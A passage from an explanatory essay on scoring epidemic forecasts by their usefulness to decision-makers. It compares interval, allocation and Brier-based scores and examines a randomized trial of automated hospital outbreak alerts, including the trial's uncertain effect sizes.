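The choice of δ can decide which forecast is better. In the worked example, if the hospital can absorb an error of 20 cases, Forecast B is better, scoring 0.31 to Forecast A's 0.38. If it can absorb 30, A is better, scoring 0.25 to B's 0.27. The order changes at about 27 cases because, for any δ below 30, B's three errors of 30 at the peak count as total failures but no worse. As with the WIS, the two forecasts get the same score in week 5, the onset.

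Marshall and colleagues first tried the score on daily forecasts of COVID-19 bed occupancy in 42 Maryland hospitals, using a model of their own. They set δ to the number of beds each hospital typically added or removed in a day, multiplied by the number of days ahead. Forecasts 14 days ahead were less certain than forecasts 2 days ahead, but they generally scored better because the hospitals had longer to correct a mistake. This is sensible if the aim is to measure usefulness, but a good WCIS then depends as much on the hospital's flexibility as on the forecaster's skill.

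They then scored the COVID-19 hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts of state admissions from May 2021 to May 2022. They set δ to the 90th percentile of each state's past changes in bed capacity over periods of up to four weeks. The forecasts consistently became much less useful during surges and declines across the country, and their usefulness varied less between states than over time.

The capacity to add beds is only a stand-in for what a state could do, and the result depends on it. The WCIS is also an improper score, so Marshall and colleagues say it should be used only to evaluate past forecasts, not to rank competing teams.

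### One user or many

The main objection to scores like these is that each fits only one kind of user. A forecasting hub serves hospital managers, national agencies and the public, and a ranking by allocation score is no use to a school nurse. An evaluator who can choose the stockpile size or the value of δ after the event can also determine, knowingly or not, which forecast ranks first.

General-purpose scores also rest on implicit assumptions about who uses the forecasts. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecaster reduces a baseline's Brier score. Richardson notes that it equals the total value of the forecasts to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Few real groups have such evenly spread ratios. For very heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the Brier skill score was only 0.06, but the value to users with low ratios was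 as high as 0.6. The weighted interval score (WIS) has a similar basis. Someone who buys supplies at a cost of C per unit, and loses L for each unit of unmet need, should buy enough that the chance of running out is C/L. Gerding and colleagues explain that averaging the resulting scores over a range of ratios gives the WIS.

So a hub that uses only the WIS has chosen which users' needs to prioritize, and it did so for mathematical convenience. It could instead show results for a range of users. The integrated allocation score, for example, averages over many possible stockpiles. For January 3, 2022, Gerding and colleagues found that rankings were fairly stable across stockpiles from 200 to 60,000, though one model fell from fourth to eighth of eleven methods when they gave all those sizes equal weight.

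A department choosing between forecasting systems faces a similar problem. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reports that in some southern European cities, a physics-based weather model is better where protection is cheap relative to the possible losses, because it has higher sensitivity. Where protection is expensive, a system with higher specificity is better.

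No decision-based score should replace the weighted interval score, and Gerding and colleagues propose theirs as an addition to it. They also accept that some uses of forecasts, such as keeping the public informed, may be impossible to express as a loss function. But for a hospital or agency that knows what it will do with a forecast, a score based on that decision is more useful than a general one.

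### Whether alarms make outbreaks smaller

Every calculation above needs an estimate of how much acting on an alarm achieves. Forecast scores don't measure this, because they compare forecasts with what happened, not with what would have happened if people had responded differently. The best way to estimate it is to issue alarms in some places but not others and compare the outcomes.

Baker, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *A Trial of Automated Outbreak Detection to Reduce Hospital Pathogen Spread*, tested automated outbreak detection in 82 US community hospitals. Software searched each hospital's laboratory results for unusual clusters of the same bacterium or fungus in the same unit or related units. It flagged a cluster if chance alone would produce one like it less than once in 200 days, a limit the researchers chose so that staff could cope with the false alarms. The software alerted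 the infection prevention team in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and ran silently in the other half. Both groups had the same instructions for responding to any outbreak they knew about.

During the 30-month trial, the software flagged 647 outbreaks across both groups, while routine methods found 23. Nine outbreaks appeared on both lists, and the software flagged seven of those first.

The alerts didn't clearly make outbreaks smaller. Compared with the two years before the trial, the number of additional cases after the first signal rose by a factor of 1.41 in hospitals that received alerts and 1.81 in those that did not. That is a relative reduction of 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 60% reduction to a 52% increase. If the true effect is zero, no trigger is worth acting on, however accurate the alarms are.

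The COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the trial, and many infection prevention teams said they were too busy to respond properly. A separate analysis of the first year, before COVID-19 admissions rose at these hospitals, found 64% fewer additional cases in the alerted group, with an interval from 1% to 87%. UCI Health's *Clinical trial identifies strategy to rapidly detect, respond to hospital outbreaks* (2024) leads with that figure and calls the tool a successful early warning system.

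The 64% is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. Much of the gap also came from the hospitals without alerts, where additional cases more than doubled from the earlier period. Additional cases fell by 22% in hospitals with alerts, but the confidence interval included no change. Still, an alarm can only help if someone has time to act on it, so the alerts plausibly worked better before the pandemic.

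Even a clear success would not transfer directly to epidemic forecasting. The software detected clusters that had already begun, often with only two or three patients, and staff could respond by improving hand hygiene and cleaning on one ward. Many of the clusters never grew after the first signal, so staff spent some of their effort on outbreaks that would have ended anyway. A city warned of a dengue season has to act on a much larger scale, probably with less control over the result.
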